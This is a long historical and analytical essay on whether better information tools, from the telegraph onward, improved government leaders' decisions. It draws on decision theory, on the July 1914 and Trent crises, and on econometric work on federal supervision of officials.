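# Did better information tools improve leaders' decisions? Evidence from the telegraph to AI advisers

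## How information can improve or harm a decision, and how to tell

Since the 1840s, governments have begun using a series of information tools, including the telegraph, codebreaking, satellite photographs, models for comparing policy options, computerised dashboards, forecasting platforms and, most recently, AI assistants. An information tool is any technology or method that gathers, carries or analyses information for decision-makers. Officials generally adopted these tools because they believed leaders would make better decisions if they knew more or knew it sooner. Whether leaders did decide better is a historical question, but most of the concepts needed to answer it come from economists, psychologists and intelligence scholars.

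The quality of information, leaders' use of it and the results that follow are separate matters, though people often confuse them. Evidence on one does not settle the others. For example, a president can ignore a sharp satellite photograph, or study it carefully and still lose the war.

### Decisions and their outcomes

Decision quality means how well a choice fits the decision maker's goals and the evidence available at the time, not how the choice turned out. The decision theorist Ward Edwards called this point elementary and wrote, "A decision is therefore a bet." Someone who bets a modest sum at even money on a nine-in-ten chance has chosen well even if they lose.

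Most people accept in principle that a decision shouldn't be judged by its outcome, but in practice they forget this. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a set of short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but carried an 8% risk of death. His physician went ahead with the operation. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, with the rest of the case unchanged.

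Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger gap between ratings of decisions with good and bad outcomes. Part of the increase may come from the design, since the students in the original experiment saw both versions of a case and many remembered their earlier answer. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed the gap. The participants were laypeople reading vignettes, but historians may have the same bias when they judge wartime decisions, because they also know how the war ended.

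Outcomes can still be fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey allow that a disaster is some reason to suspect a bad choice if an evaluator does not know what the decision maker knew. Evaluators can also learn something about the odds from the results of many similar decisions, but leaders seldom face many similar wars.

### The five links from the world to an action

Information must go through five steps before it can change a result: collection, transmission to the people who need it, analysis of what it means, uptake, and action in time to matter. Uptake means that the decision maker takes the information in and lets it affect the choice. The traditional diagram of intelligence work ends when a finished report goes out to its readers, so it leaves out uptake and action.

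A large improvement in one link can have a small effect on the whole chain. Suppose information must pass through five links to get from the field to a timely action, and each link works 80% of the time, independently of the others. The information then leads to timely action about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A tool that makes one link perfect raises this only to about 41%.

The economist Herbert Simon described a case of this kind in a talk published in 1971, which Caulfield (2018) quotes at length in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*. A foreign ministry's teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world, so the ministry replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently no one asked whether the people who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could cope with the larger volume. The new printers delivered dispatches faster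 but did not help anyone absorb them, and may have made that harder.

The later links matter most in warnings of attack. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, drew seven principles of warning from the literature and practitioners. Under these principles, among other things, a warning must leave leaders enough time to decide and to carry out the decision, it must be an explicit communication, and it should persuade. An accurate paragraph deep in a long assessment does not meet the last two requirements.

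Leaders can receive an accurate warning and still not take their strongest measures in time. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American agencies correctly forecast the invasion and its timing and made much of their intelligence public, according to *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief by a former US defence intelligence official. Yet governments imposed their most consequential sanctions, and greatly increased their lethal aid to Kyiv, only after Russian forces had crossed the border. The writer considers this a failure to act. Perhaps it was, but the piece does not show that earlier sanctions would have stopped the invasion, and a government can believe a warning and still judge that it is better to wait.

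The sequence of five links is also a simplification. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that analysis and decision interact and do not simply follow one another. Because leaders often dismiss correct estimates, he thought it impossible to separate intelligence failure from policy failure, and he attributed the major failures mainly to leaders' psychology, not to analysts missing relevant data. The links are best read as a list of places to look for a tool's effect.

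### What a report is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected result from choosing after seeing a report rather than before. In symbols,

$$V=\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid s]\;-\;\max_a E[u(a)]$$

where *s* runs over the possible reports, *a* over the available actions, and *u(a)* is the payoff from an action. The chooser picks the best action for each possible report, averages the results by how likely each report is, and subtracts what the best choice without a report would have brought. For someone indifferent to risk, analysts usually state the value in money. Where attitudes to risk matter, as *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains, they use either the rise in expected utility or the most that the person should pay for the report.

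Suppose a leader is considering an intervention that has a 0.3 probability of success. Success is worth +100, failure −60, and staying out 0. Without a report, the expected value of intervening is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12, so the leader stays out and gets 0.

Now suppose the leader receives a report that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the intervention would succeed. In 100 such situations, 30 of which would end in success, the report is correctly positive in 24 of the 30 and mistakenly positive in 14 of the other 70. Intervening only on these 38 positive reports brings 24 × 100 − 14 × 60 = 1,560. The report is therefore worth 15.6 per situation, compared with 30 for a perfect one.

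Suppose next that the leader's subordinates want the intervention and secretly turn half of the negative reports positive. Of the 62 negative reports, 6 were about interventions that would have succeeded and 56 were about ones that would have failed. Changing half of them makes the leader undertake 3 more interventions that succeed and 28 more that fail, and the gain falls to 1.8. If the subordinates change 60%, a leader who trusts the reports does slightly worse than with no tool.

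| Negative reports turned positive | Positive reports per 100 | Successes among them | Gain per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38 | 24 | +15.6 |
| 50% | 69 | 27 | +1.8 |
| 60% | 75.2 | 27.6 | −0.96 |
| all | 100 | 30 | −12 |

The losses occur when leaders trust reports that subordinates have altered. At these payoffs, intervening makes sense only when the chance of success is above 37.5%. After an honest positive report, the chance is 63%. When subordinates change 60% of negative reports to positive, the chance after a positive report falls to just under 37%, but a leader who trusts the reports still believes it is 63% and intervenes. A leader who knew about the changes would ignore the reports and not intervene, for a result of 0.

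An honest report that carries some information can also be worthless if it wouldn't change the decision. If this one were right only 55% of the time, a positive report would raise the chance of success from 30% to about 34%, and the leader would still stay out. People seem to want such reports anyway. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a physician ordered a test so inaccurate that the right treatment was the same whatever the result. Their students rated the decision to order it between 1.15 and 1.40, on the "correct" side of the scale.

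### Blackwell's theorem

The American statistician David Blackwell proved that a more informative signal, if honest, cannot hurt a rational person who decides alone and gives up nothing to read it. He proved this first in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and then for a wider class of cases in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

One signal is more informative than another, in the exact sense used here, if someone could produce the second from the first by adding noise, without observing the world again. Statisticians call this garbling, and subordinates who flip half the negative reports at random are doing it. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) restates the theorem that one signal is a garbling of another exactly when every rational chooser, whatever the stakes, does at least as well with the other. One direction of the proof is easy, because whoever holds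 the cleaner signal could always add the noise and then choose as the holder of the noisier one would, so the cleaner signal cannot be worse.

The theorem leaves many pairs of tools unranked, because neither is a garbled version of the other. In an example from Baron and Hershey's materials, one test correctly identifies disease A in 92% of the patients who have it and disease B in 80%, while another identifies 86% and 98%. If the two diseases are equally common and missing A is three times as bad as missing B, the tests are equally good. The first test is better if missing A is more than three times as bad, and the second is better if it is less than three times as bad. Similarly, neither a quick, rough report nor a slow, exact one may be better for every decision, so it may be impossible to say which tool is better without specifying the decision.

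### Four conditions that fail in government

Blackwell's chooser faces only nature, whereas a leader depends on people who have a stake in what the leader does. The officers who rated the security of South Vietnam's hamlets, and the local officials in China who had pollution monitors in their districts, had careers that could depend on the readings. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a superior has trouble getting honest reports and faithful work from subordinates with interests of their own. The doctored reports described above are one form of it, in which the leader does not know that the reports were altered.

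Learning more can leave a leader worse off even when no one fools them. Whitmeyer's *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) models a receiver who learns something independently before an informed sender with different interests decides what to convey. This learning never hurts the receiver in some small games, but it can when there are at least three possible states of the world and at least three possible actions. What the receiver already believes affects how much the sender has reason to reveal, and the receiver may lose more from what the sender withholds than the extra facts were worth.

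Reading also takes time and attention. Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In passages reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he argued that most of the burden of information falls on its recipients, and that a new computer or office reduces the demands on an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it sends on. Betts recalled that even as a low-level member of the National Security Council staff he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work. Scarce attention also makes it easier for a dishonest reporter to mislead people. In the panel discussion published with Simon's talk, the economist Martin Shubik pointed out that one can swindle unwary investors by giving them additional financial detail that they do not understand.

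Opponents adapt to what a government can see and usually acquire the same tools. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) use the textbook case of two competing manufacturers. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the price is 120 minus the firms' combined output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their output at the same moment, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If one firm can see the other's output before choosing its own, the rival, knowing this, commits to 60 units. The better-informed firm's best reply is to make 30, which earns it 900. Its information is accurate and free, yet it would be better off if both firms knew that it could not look. A government can be in the same position when an adversary moves troops because it knows the government will see the movement and would suffer losses by responding. Bertschinger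 and colleagues also work out when giving all the players less information would make them all better off.

Leaders also have goals other than accuracy, such as staying in office, keeping an ally or justifying a policy they have already announced. The organisation theorists Feldman and March noted that organisations regularly gather more information than they use and still ask for more, which makes little sense in terms of decision theory. They attributed this to social norms that give the use of information a symbolic role. If they are right, a government may buy an expensive tool and consult it constantly without any of its decisions depending on it.

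Motives also affect what leaders do with a warning they believe. A contributor to The Cipher Brief writes that an official who acts on a false alarm suffers visible, personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one is shared by predecessors, peers and the institution. Betts gives the example of Israel, whose command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility when no attack followed the May alarm, and he could not persuade his colleagues in the autumn, when he was right.

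### Calibration and the Brier score

Where forecasters state probabilities, researchers can measure accuracy directly. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% occur. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

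- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

If eight out of ten such events happen, the average is 0.16. A forecaster who gave all ten a 100% probability would score 0.20, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The value of a forecast depends on whether it differs between cases that call for different actions, and on whether someone then chooses differently. A good accuracy score doesn't guarantee either. Betts repeats an old story about an official who worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues told him war was coming, and every year he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. If his denials are counted as 47 annual forecasts of a 0% chance of war, his Brier score is 2/47, or about 0.04, where 0 is perfect. If he had given a 4% chance every year, he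 would also have been almost perfectly calibrated. Either way, a minister could not have learned from him which years were dangerous.

### Why the historical record is hard to read

Historians can reconstruct what a leader knew and said, but they can only conjecture what the same leader would have done with slower or poorer information. Warnings make this harder because a successful one can remove the evidence that it was right. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's argument that if analysts predict an attack and the attacker calls it off because surprise is gone, the prediction turns out false and the analysts look incompetent.

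Failures also attract far more study than successes. Baron and Hershey observe that governments do not usually appoint commissions of inquiry into policies that went well. Introducing an interview with Betts, the US Army War College publication War Room said that intelligence successes, such as thwarted attacks, far outnumber failures but get less attention. Secrecy makes that hard to check. Either way, the scholarship has grown up around disasters. The case studies Betts used in 1978 include Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, the Korean War and the October War of 1973. His conclusion that leaders are mostly at fault may well be right about surprise attacks that succeeded, but such cases cannot show how often leaders listen.

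The example of the leader with the honest 80% report shows how misleading it can be to study only failures. Without the report, this leader never intervened and so never failed. With it, 14 of every 100 situations end in a failed intervention, each with a mistaken positive report on file. A historian who studied only those 14 would conclude that the tool had made the government's decisions worse, when in fact it raised the expected result from 0 to 15.6. Hindsight adds to this bias because people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, so the report's error seems more obvious than it was at the time.

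New tools arrive with other changes. The telegraph spread alongside the railway and the steamship, and ministries adopted computers when their staffs and duties were already growing. Governments that adopt a tool early may also be richer or better run than those that adopt it late, which would make their decisions look better even if the tool did nothing.

Some kinds of evidence partly overcome this problem. If similar offices received a tool at different dates, researchers can compare the change in offices that had it with the change in those still waiting. They can also score forecasts properly if people wrote down many of them in advance. Archives sometimes show who read a report, on what day, and what that person had intended to do the day before. Such records are good evidence of whether the reader used the report, but weak evidence of whether it led to better results. Archives are usually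 the only evidence for decisions of war and peace, because these are few and unlike one another.

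## The telegraph and crisis diplomacy, 1812 to 1917

The electric telegraph sent text along a wire as coded pulses. As governments connected their capitals from the 1840s onward, messages that had taken days or weeks began to arrive within hours. The telegraph improved transmission, one of the five links between the world and an action.

The fullest study of the telegraph's effect on diplomacy is *Under the Wire* (2003) by David Nickles, a historian at the US State Department. Its three parts cover control (whether the envoy or the capital decides), speed, and the medium itself, including its costs, errors and espionage. They open with the War of 1812, the *Trent* affair of 1861 and the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, respectively. Nickles argued that the telegraph helped to centralise foreign ministries and that faster disputes invited more emotional decisions. He also thought that public opinion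 often pushed governments towards war when a crisis developed quickly. If he is right, getting information sooner sometimes made decisions worse.

No telegraph connected London and Washington in 1812 or 1861, so arguments about those two crises concern what a cable would have changed.

### Control: would a cable have prevented the War of 1812?

In 1812 Britain was at war with Napoleon, and each side was trying to cut off the other's trade. Britain's rules, the Orders in Council, barred neutral ships from carrying goods to the European continent unless they first stopped at a British port and paid for a licence, according to the blog post *June 23 1812* (2012). Americans resented the Orders and impressment, the Royal Navy's practice of taking sailors off American ships to serve in its own. British manufacturers disliked the Orders too.

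On 16 June 1812 the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, told the House of Commons that the government would suspend the Orders in Council. The US Senate voted for war on 17 June, by 19 to 13, and President James Madison signed the declaration the next day. Britain formally revoked the Orders on 23 June, and Castlereagh notified Jonathan Russell, the US representative in London. London did not learn of the war until the end of July, and Washington did not hear of the repeal until August.

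Few wars look as easy to prevent with faster news as the War of 1812. A working cable could have brought Castlereagh's announcement to the Senate before it voted. Three changed votes would have produced a tie and defeated the war bill.

Madison's conduct after he learned of the repeal counts against this view. In a declaration of January 1813, printed in The Gazette, the British government complained that the United States had been officially informed of the repeal but did not consider it enough by itself to restore peace. That is one belligerent's account, but the American terms for an armistice did include an end to impressment, which Britain refused. Still, Madison's response in August is not a reliable guide to what he would have done in June. American troops had crossed into Canada by then, and it was probably harder for him to call off a war with one grievance unsettled than it would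 have been not to start it. A cable would probably have delayed the vote, but whether it would have prevented the war depends on whether impressment alone could later have persuaded the Senate to vote for war. American Heritage's *If Only Mr. Madison Had Waited* raises the possibility that Madison was yielding to "intolerable pressures at home and abroad", which a cable would not have removed.

A cable would also have changed the years before the war. In April 1809 David Erskine, the British minister in Washington, went beyond his instructions and promised that Britain would withdraw the Orders as they affected American ships. Madison reopened trade. The British government disowned the agreement when it saw the terms, but Americans didn't learn this until about three months after Erskine's promise. With a cable, Erskine could have asked London first, and Madison would have had one less reason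 to distrust British offers.

Envoys like Erskine used their own judgement because nobody could answer their questions in time. Steury (2004), reviewing Nickles's *Under the Wire* for a CIA journal, writes that the telegraph let ministries send more instructions and demand more reports, so ambassadors lost much of their freedom of action. But he suspects that Nickles paid too much attention to diplomats' complaints, since most governments would still hesitate to ignore a senior ambassador. Publishers Weekly (2003) reports that Nickles himself found that telegraphy did not always deprive diplomats of their autonomy.

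Centralisation improves decisions only where the capital understands the situation better than its envoy. London was right to want control over Erskine, or at least entitled to it. In 1914 the envoy had the better judgement. On 30 June, two days after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, the German ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, reported that he was warning the Austrians against hasty steps. Kaiser Wilhelm II asked in the margin who had authorised him to do that, and Tschirschky soon took a harder line. Tschirschky had sent his report on paper rather than by telegram, so the Kaiser did not need the telegraph to bring him into line. Two anecdotes cannot show which pattern is more common. Statistical studies of telegraphs and railways give better evidence on that question.

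### Speed: the *Trent* affair

On 8 November 1861, early in the American Civil War, Captain Charles Wilkes of the Union navy, acting without orders, stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* near Cuba and seized two Confederate envoys, James Mason and John Slidell. The North celebrated him as a hero. The British cabinet demanded the envoys' release and an apology, and sent troops to Canada.

An Atlantic cable had carried messages for a few weeks in 1858, but no lasting one existed until 1866, so every message between the two governments crossed the ocean by ship.

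| Message | Event or date of dispatch | Reached the other government | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of the seizure, to London | 8 November | 27 November | 19 |
| British demand, to Washington | 30 November | 18 December | 18 |
| American agreement, to London | 27 December | 8 January | 12 |

Sixty-one days after Wilkes seized the envoys, London learned that they would go free. For 49 of those days, one government or the other was waiting for a message to arrive.

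Many people have credited this delay with keeping the peace. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Trent Affair* calls it critical, and the National Museum of American Diplomacy's *The Trent Affair* credits long communication times along with diplomacy and pragmatic leadership. Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington who delivered the demand, often said in later years that a transatlantic telegraph would have made war unavoidable.

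Tempers in London cooled before any American answer could have arrived. When the news broke, an American living there wrote to the US secretary of state, William Seward, that 999 Britons in a thousand would declare for immediate war. By 16 December, the foreign secretary, Lord Russell, was telling the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, that he did not think the country would approve an immediate declaration of war. If the Americans sent a reasoned refusal, Russell wanted to ask them again.

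The legal advice also suggests that anger affected judgement. On 11 November, before news of the seizure reached London, the government's lawyers advised that under Britain's own precedents an American warship could stop such a steamer and take the envoys off. After the news arrived, they held that Wilkes had broken the law by removing the men himself instead of bringing the ship before a court. The change suited the government, though the lawyers may simply have examined a real case more closely than a hypothetical one.

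The delay could have prevented a war only if leaders were ready to start one in the first few days. *Lessons in Diplomacy* (2017), by the historian Niels Eichhorn in the Journal of the Civil War Era, disputes that they were. Eichhorn argues that the Crimean War of the 1850s had made Palmerston much more cautious, although historians often quote him telling his cabinet that he would be damned if he stood for the insult, and that the troops went to Canada to defend it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Trent Affair* lists slow news among the reasons for peace but gives most weight to the cost of a war, which both governments understood. The National Museum of American Diplomacy points out that American bonds were falling just when Washington needed to borrow for the Civil War.

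The argument also assumes that a cable would have carried the insults but not the explanations. At the end of November Seward wrote to his minister in London, Charles Francis Adams, that Wilkes had acted without instructions. Adams could not tell Russell until 19 December. The cabinet therefore drafted its demand without knowing whether Washington had ordered the seizure, and Prince Albert, the Queen's husband, softened the draft by adding a hope that it had not. With a cable, Seward could have confirmed within a day that Washington had not ordered it, if he had been willing to disown Wilkes, whom crowds were still cheering.

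Diplomats could also choose to create delay. Lyons had orders to give Seward seven days to reply once he formally presented the demand. He described it to Seward on 19 December, let him read it unofficially, and put off the formal presentation until the 23rd. Lincoln's cabinet debated it on Christmas Day, agreed on the 26th to give up the envoys, and replied on the 27th. A cable would have let London press Lyons for an answer, but he could still have given Seward the extra days.

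Lyons's later verdict needs qualifying, because on 31 December 1861 he wrote to Russell that Britain's military preparations were the real cause of the American surrender. If he was right, the slow mail helped partly by giving the Americans time to see that the threat was serious, and a cable might have conveyed that sooner.

### Public pressure on a short crisis

The *Trent* affair suggests a plausible mechanism for Nickles's point about public opinion. The British public was furious for a week or two and then had second thoughts. In a crisis that goes from insult to decision in three days, leaders decide while the public is still angry.

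In 1870 a shortened telegram helped Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chancellor, exploit public anger and provoke France into declaring war. The King of Prussia had met the French ambassador at the spa town of Ems and telegraphed a long account of the conversation to Berlin, leaving Bismarck free to publish it. According to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*, Bismarck first checked that the army was ready. He then cut the telegram for the press without rewriting its sentences, and the result read as a snub. France declared war six days after the meeting. TheArticle suggests that the king would have avoided an immediate confrontation if he had drafted his own reply. Bismarck wanted the war and was not overwhelmed by the speed of communication.

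### July 1914

The claim that speed removes time for reflection rests mainly on the crisis that began the First World War. The British diplomat Ernest Satow wrote in his 1917 guide to diplomatic practice that the telegraph and telephone left no time for reflection or consultation and forced hasty decisions on vital matters. The historian Stephen Kern developed the idea in *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983), arguing that diplomats used to a slower pace could not cope with the volume and speed of the messages. Jovan Kurbalija, director of the diplomatic training body DiploFoundation, repeats the argument in *From Telegraph (1914) to Twitter (2014)*, published by CircleID. He adds that the telegraph gave rulers a false sense of being present, so they stayed on holiday instead of meeting.

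At 6 p.m. on 23 July 1914 the Austro-Hungarian envoy handed Serbia an ultimatum and gave it 48 hours to answer. Serbia replied minutes before the deadline on the 25th and accepted most of the demands, but the envoy broke off relations and left Belgrade on the 6.30 train. On the 26th the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, telegraphed Paris, Berlin and Rome to propose a four-power conference. Germany declined the next day.

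On the morning of 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's reply, more than two days after Serbia had handed it over. He wrote that every reason for war was now gone, and suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and negotiate. About an hour later Vienna declared war. Advance's *The Telegram That Opened the Century's Slaughterhouse* recounts that the declaration went by uncoded telegram, in French, to the Serbian prime minister, Nikola Pašić. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not send the Kaiser's suggestion to Vienna until 10.15 that night, and he left out the Kaiser's view that there was no longer any reason for war.

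Early on 29 July the Tsar and the Kaiser appealed to each other for help in telegrams that crossed. At 9.12 that evening Berlin received a telegram that Prince Lichnowsky, its ambassador in London, had sent three hours earlier. It reported Grey's warning that Britain might not stand aside if France was drawn in. At 2.55 the next morning Bethmann telegraphed Vienna to urge it to accept mediation.

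At 9.30 p.m. on 29 July 1914, operators at the central telegraph office in St Petersburg were ready to send the order for general mobilisation across the Russian empire. Tsar Nicholas II stopped them after reading a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser. His ministers and generals changed his mind the following afternoon, and the order went out that evening.

On 31 July 1914 Germany gave Russia 12 hours (24 according to CircleID) to halt its mobilisation, and gave France 18 hours to say whether it would stay neutral. On 4 August Britain gave Germany about five hours to answer its ultimatum over the invasion of Belgium.

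These times offer some support for Satow and Kern. Almost nine hours passed between Lichnowsky's telegram leaving London and Bethmann's new advice leaving Berlin. At that pace, a 12-hour ultimatum left time for little more than one such exchange, and a five-hour ultimatum left time for none. A single order could mobilise an army, whereas a mediated compromise required several rounds of telegrams between at least four capitals.

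But the governments set those deadlines themselves and had military reasons to keep them short. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia's army was fully assembled. Once Russia began to mobilise, each day of talks seemed to reduce Germany's advantage, and would have done so however the news travelled.

Steury makes a simpler objection, that speed "certainly was not the issue", because Vienna took more than three weeks after the assassination to issue its ultimatum. Vienna waited because the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, opposed an attack until mid-July, many soldiers were on leave for the harvest, and it wanted the French president to leave St Petersburg first so that he and the Russians could not agree on a response in person. Germany promised its support on 5 and 6 July, after a letter that an Austrian diplomat had carried to Berlin and face-to-face conversations,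 so the leaders who made these choices had time to think about them.

Other governments also had time to respond. Mental Floss' *Missed Signals* reports that the German ambassador in Rome hinted at the plan to the Italian foreign minister on 11 July. The minister telegraphed the news to Italy's ambassadors, and Russian spies apparently intercepted it. Diplomatic circles therefore had the news more than a week before the ultimatum, but diplomats on all sides missed its importance. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* reports that all the great-power governments feared that a major European war was bound to come soon. This fatalism may help to explain why they failed to act on the news, since leaders who thought war was inevitable had less reason to spend the extra week trying to prevent it.

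Steury's reply does not cover the final week. Vienna may have chosen war with Serbia without hurrying, and haste may then have helped spread the war to the rest of Europe. This is the most defensible version of the speed argument, but the telegrams of that week only partly support it. Serbia's reply reached the Kaiser late, and Bethmann held back the Kaiser's suggestion for about twelve hours and then weakened it. Faster and more faithful communication would have helped there. Telegrams also changed two leaders' minds in favor of peace, the Tsar's on the evening of the 29th and Bethmann's a few hours later.

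Kurbalija's preference for meetings is harder to support. He cites the Congress of Vienna in 1814 as an example of how leaders negotiated before the telegraph, but it met to settle Europe after a war, not to prevent one. The talks in Berlin and Potsdam in early July 1914 were also meetings, though between allies, and they made the war more likely.

### What a few crises can show

Communication was slow before the war of 1812, but also during the crisis of 1861, which ended peacefully. Leaders had the telegraph before the wars of 1870 and 1914. The great powers also had it during the confrontation between Britain and France over Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911, and the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, and they did not fight one another on any of those occasions. July 1914 had the worst outcome of these crises, so it is weak evidence on its own about the telegraph's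 effect.

The telegraph was not enough to cause a war, but it may have made wars more likely. If it raised the chance that a crisis would end in war from 10% to 15%, twelve crises would lead to 1.8 wars on average instead of 1.2. That increase would matter a great deal to the people living through it, but no historian could detect it from a dozen cases that also differed in their armies, alliances and leaders. Modern crisis data cover more cases but have some of the same problem.

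Whether leaders used the information they received is easier to trace. The times on the telegrams of 29 and 30 July show that Bethmann changed his advice soon after Lichnowsky's warning arrived, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. FCO Historians' *If Twitter had existed in 1914* (2014) describes how the British Foreign Office's historians tweeted extracts from its telegrams and despatches in real time, a hundred years later. Reading the documents in that order guards against hindsight because readers have not yet seen the later messages, but it cannot show what Bethmann would have done if Grey's warning had taken a week to reach him.

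### The medium: cost, errors and interception

Cost limited what officials sent by telegraph. On 23 November 1866 Seward sent his first enciphered message over the new Atlantic cable, to France, and was horrified to learn that it had cost $19,540.50, which Steury puts at three times Seward's annual salary. Prices fell considerably over the next half-century but were still high enough to discourage use. On 13 July 1914 Frank Mallett, the American vice-consul general in Budapest, sent a warning of war by post because his superiors had told him to economise. It reached Washington on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war.

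Washington could probably have done little with an earlier warning, so saving the money may have done no harm. But Mallett had to weigh a definite expense against a benefit that only his superiors could judge. Officials in small posts face the same choice whenever their own office pays for a message that benefits someone else.

Telegrams also created a great deal of work. Embassy staff had to encode and encipher outgoing messages and decipher incoming ones, and the volume kept growing. The telegraph added to the demands on the people at each end of the line, much as faster printers later added to the demands on staff in Simon's foreign ministry.

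Transmission errors made diplomats' work harder. On 3 August 1914 the German ambassador in Paris, Wilhelm von Schoen, received instructions for declaring war on France that were so garbled he could decipher only parts of them. He delivered the declaration anyway. The errors did little harm because the German government had already decided on war, but similar errors in an offer of mediation might have mattered a good deal.

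Interception could do more damage than either cost or garbling. To read a letter, a spy had to waylay a courier or open a diplomatic bag, usually at some risk of discovery. Telegrams passed over commercial cables and through other countries, and governments routinely kept copies of those sent from their territory. Steury suggests that the modern intelligence service began with the arrival of the telegraph.

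Early in the First World War, Britain cut Germany's undersea cables, so Germany had to borrow other countries' lines to reach its embassy in Washington. One of them belonged to the US State Department, which had allowed German diplomats to use it for peace negotiations. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used this line to propose an alliance with Mexico. Germany was about to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning. If the United States went to war over this, Mexico was to fight on Germany's side and recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The message went to the German ambassador in Washington, Count Bernstorff, who forwarded it to Mexico City.

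The State Department's line ran over British-controlled cables, and British naval intelligence was reading the traffic. The version of Zimmermann's telegram that reached Bernstorff's embassy was so garbled that his staff struggled to decipher it, and Steury thinks Rear Admiral Reginald Hall, the head of British naval intelligence, probably had a better copy. Hall wanted the Americans to see the telegram without learning that he was also reading their messages. His agents obtained the copy that Bernstorff had forwarded to Mexico, so the leak appeared to have happened there. The news broke on 1 March, Zimmermann admitted two days later that the telegram was genuine, and the United States declared war on 6 April.

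Mexico was unlikely to accept, so the plan had little to offer Germany even if it stayed secret. Zimmermann sent it through a channel that exposed it to the British, who gained useful propaganda from a proposal that Mexico might otherwise have politely refused. The telegram affected American opinion at once, but it may only have hastened a decision to enter the war that was already likely. Steury considers it virtually certain that the submarine campaign alone would have brought the United States into the war, and German submarines sank several American ships in March.

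The telegram gave President Woodrow Wilson accurate information about a country he might soon have to fight. But it came from a government that wanted him in the war, chose which German messages to show him, and hid from him that it was also reading his.

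## Telegraphs, railways and the control of distant officials

Economists have measured what railways and telegraphs changed using staff lists and price records, which offer far more cases than diplomatic crises do. Most of this work concerns ordinary administration, such as collecting customs duties and reporting floods, where a government's main difficulty was finding out what its own officials were doing.

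### Trust in place of supervision

In the early nineteenth century Washington had few ways to check on federal employees elsewhere. Inspectors visited each local branch of the Land Office about once a year, so local officials had plenty of time to hide fraud. Some customs collectors undervalued imports to attract ships to their ports, because more traffic brought them more fees. Historians estimate that the man who ran the New York custom house from 1829 to 1838 took more than $1 million through embezzlement and bribes.

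Politicians therefore tried to hire people they could trust. A senior Treasury official wrote in 1837 that the only safeguard against fraud was "the heart and conscience of the individual". When the novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne became customs surveyor at Salem in 1846, he asked the Treasury secretary to replace two inspectors he called incompetent with two "firm friends of the administration".

Social scientists call this kind of government patrimonial because it rests on personal loyalty rather than rules. It can grow only as fast as leaders find people they trust, and it loses experience whenever new leaders bring in their own people. When the presidency changed parties in 1861, 72% of federal employees left, compared with 35% when it changed parties in 1897.

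The German sociologist Max Weber thought that modern bureaucracy required good communications. A government that can check on its officials from the capital can hire strangers, keep them longer and open offices in more places. Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, tested this idea on the United States. They digitised the 15,801 pages of federal staff lists from 1817 to 1905 and identified the county where each person worked.

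They counted the federal government as present in a county if it had at least one civilian employee there outside the Post Office. They left out the Post Office because it was so large.

### How to isolate the effect of Washington

Railways cut the average journey between Washington and an American county from more than 100 hours in 1830 to less than 40 in 1900. But companies built railways where they expected business, and a growing county would have attracted tax collectors anyway. Mastrorocco and Teso needed to separate the effect of being easier to supervise from the effect of being richer. Their main equation is

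$$y_{ct}=\alpha_c+\gamma_t+\beta\log T_{ct}+\delta_t f(D_c)+X_{ct}\theta+\varepsilon_{ct}$$

where *y* is 1 if the government was present in county *c* in year *t* and 0 otherwise, and *T* is the travel time to Washington. The term α removes permanent differences between counties, and γ removes changes that affected the whole country in a given year, such as the Civil War's demand for revenue. *D* is the distance to Washington in a straight line, and the δ term lets near and far counties develop differently over time. The quantity of interest is β, the effect of travel time.

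*X* controls for the railway track inside each county, so β depends only on track laid elsewhere. Track elsewhere can still make a county richer by helping it to sell its goods, so Mastrorocco and Teso also control for market access, a measure of how cheaply a county could trade with all the others, with more weight on populous ones.

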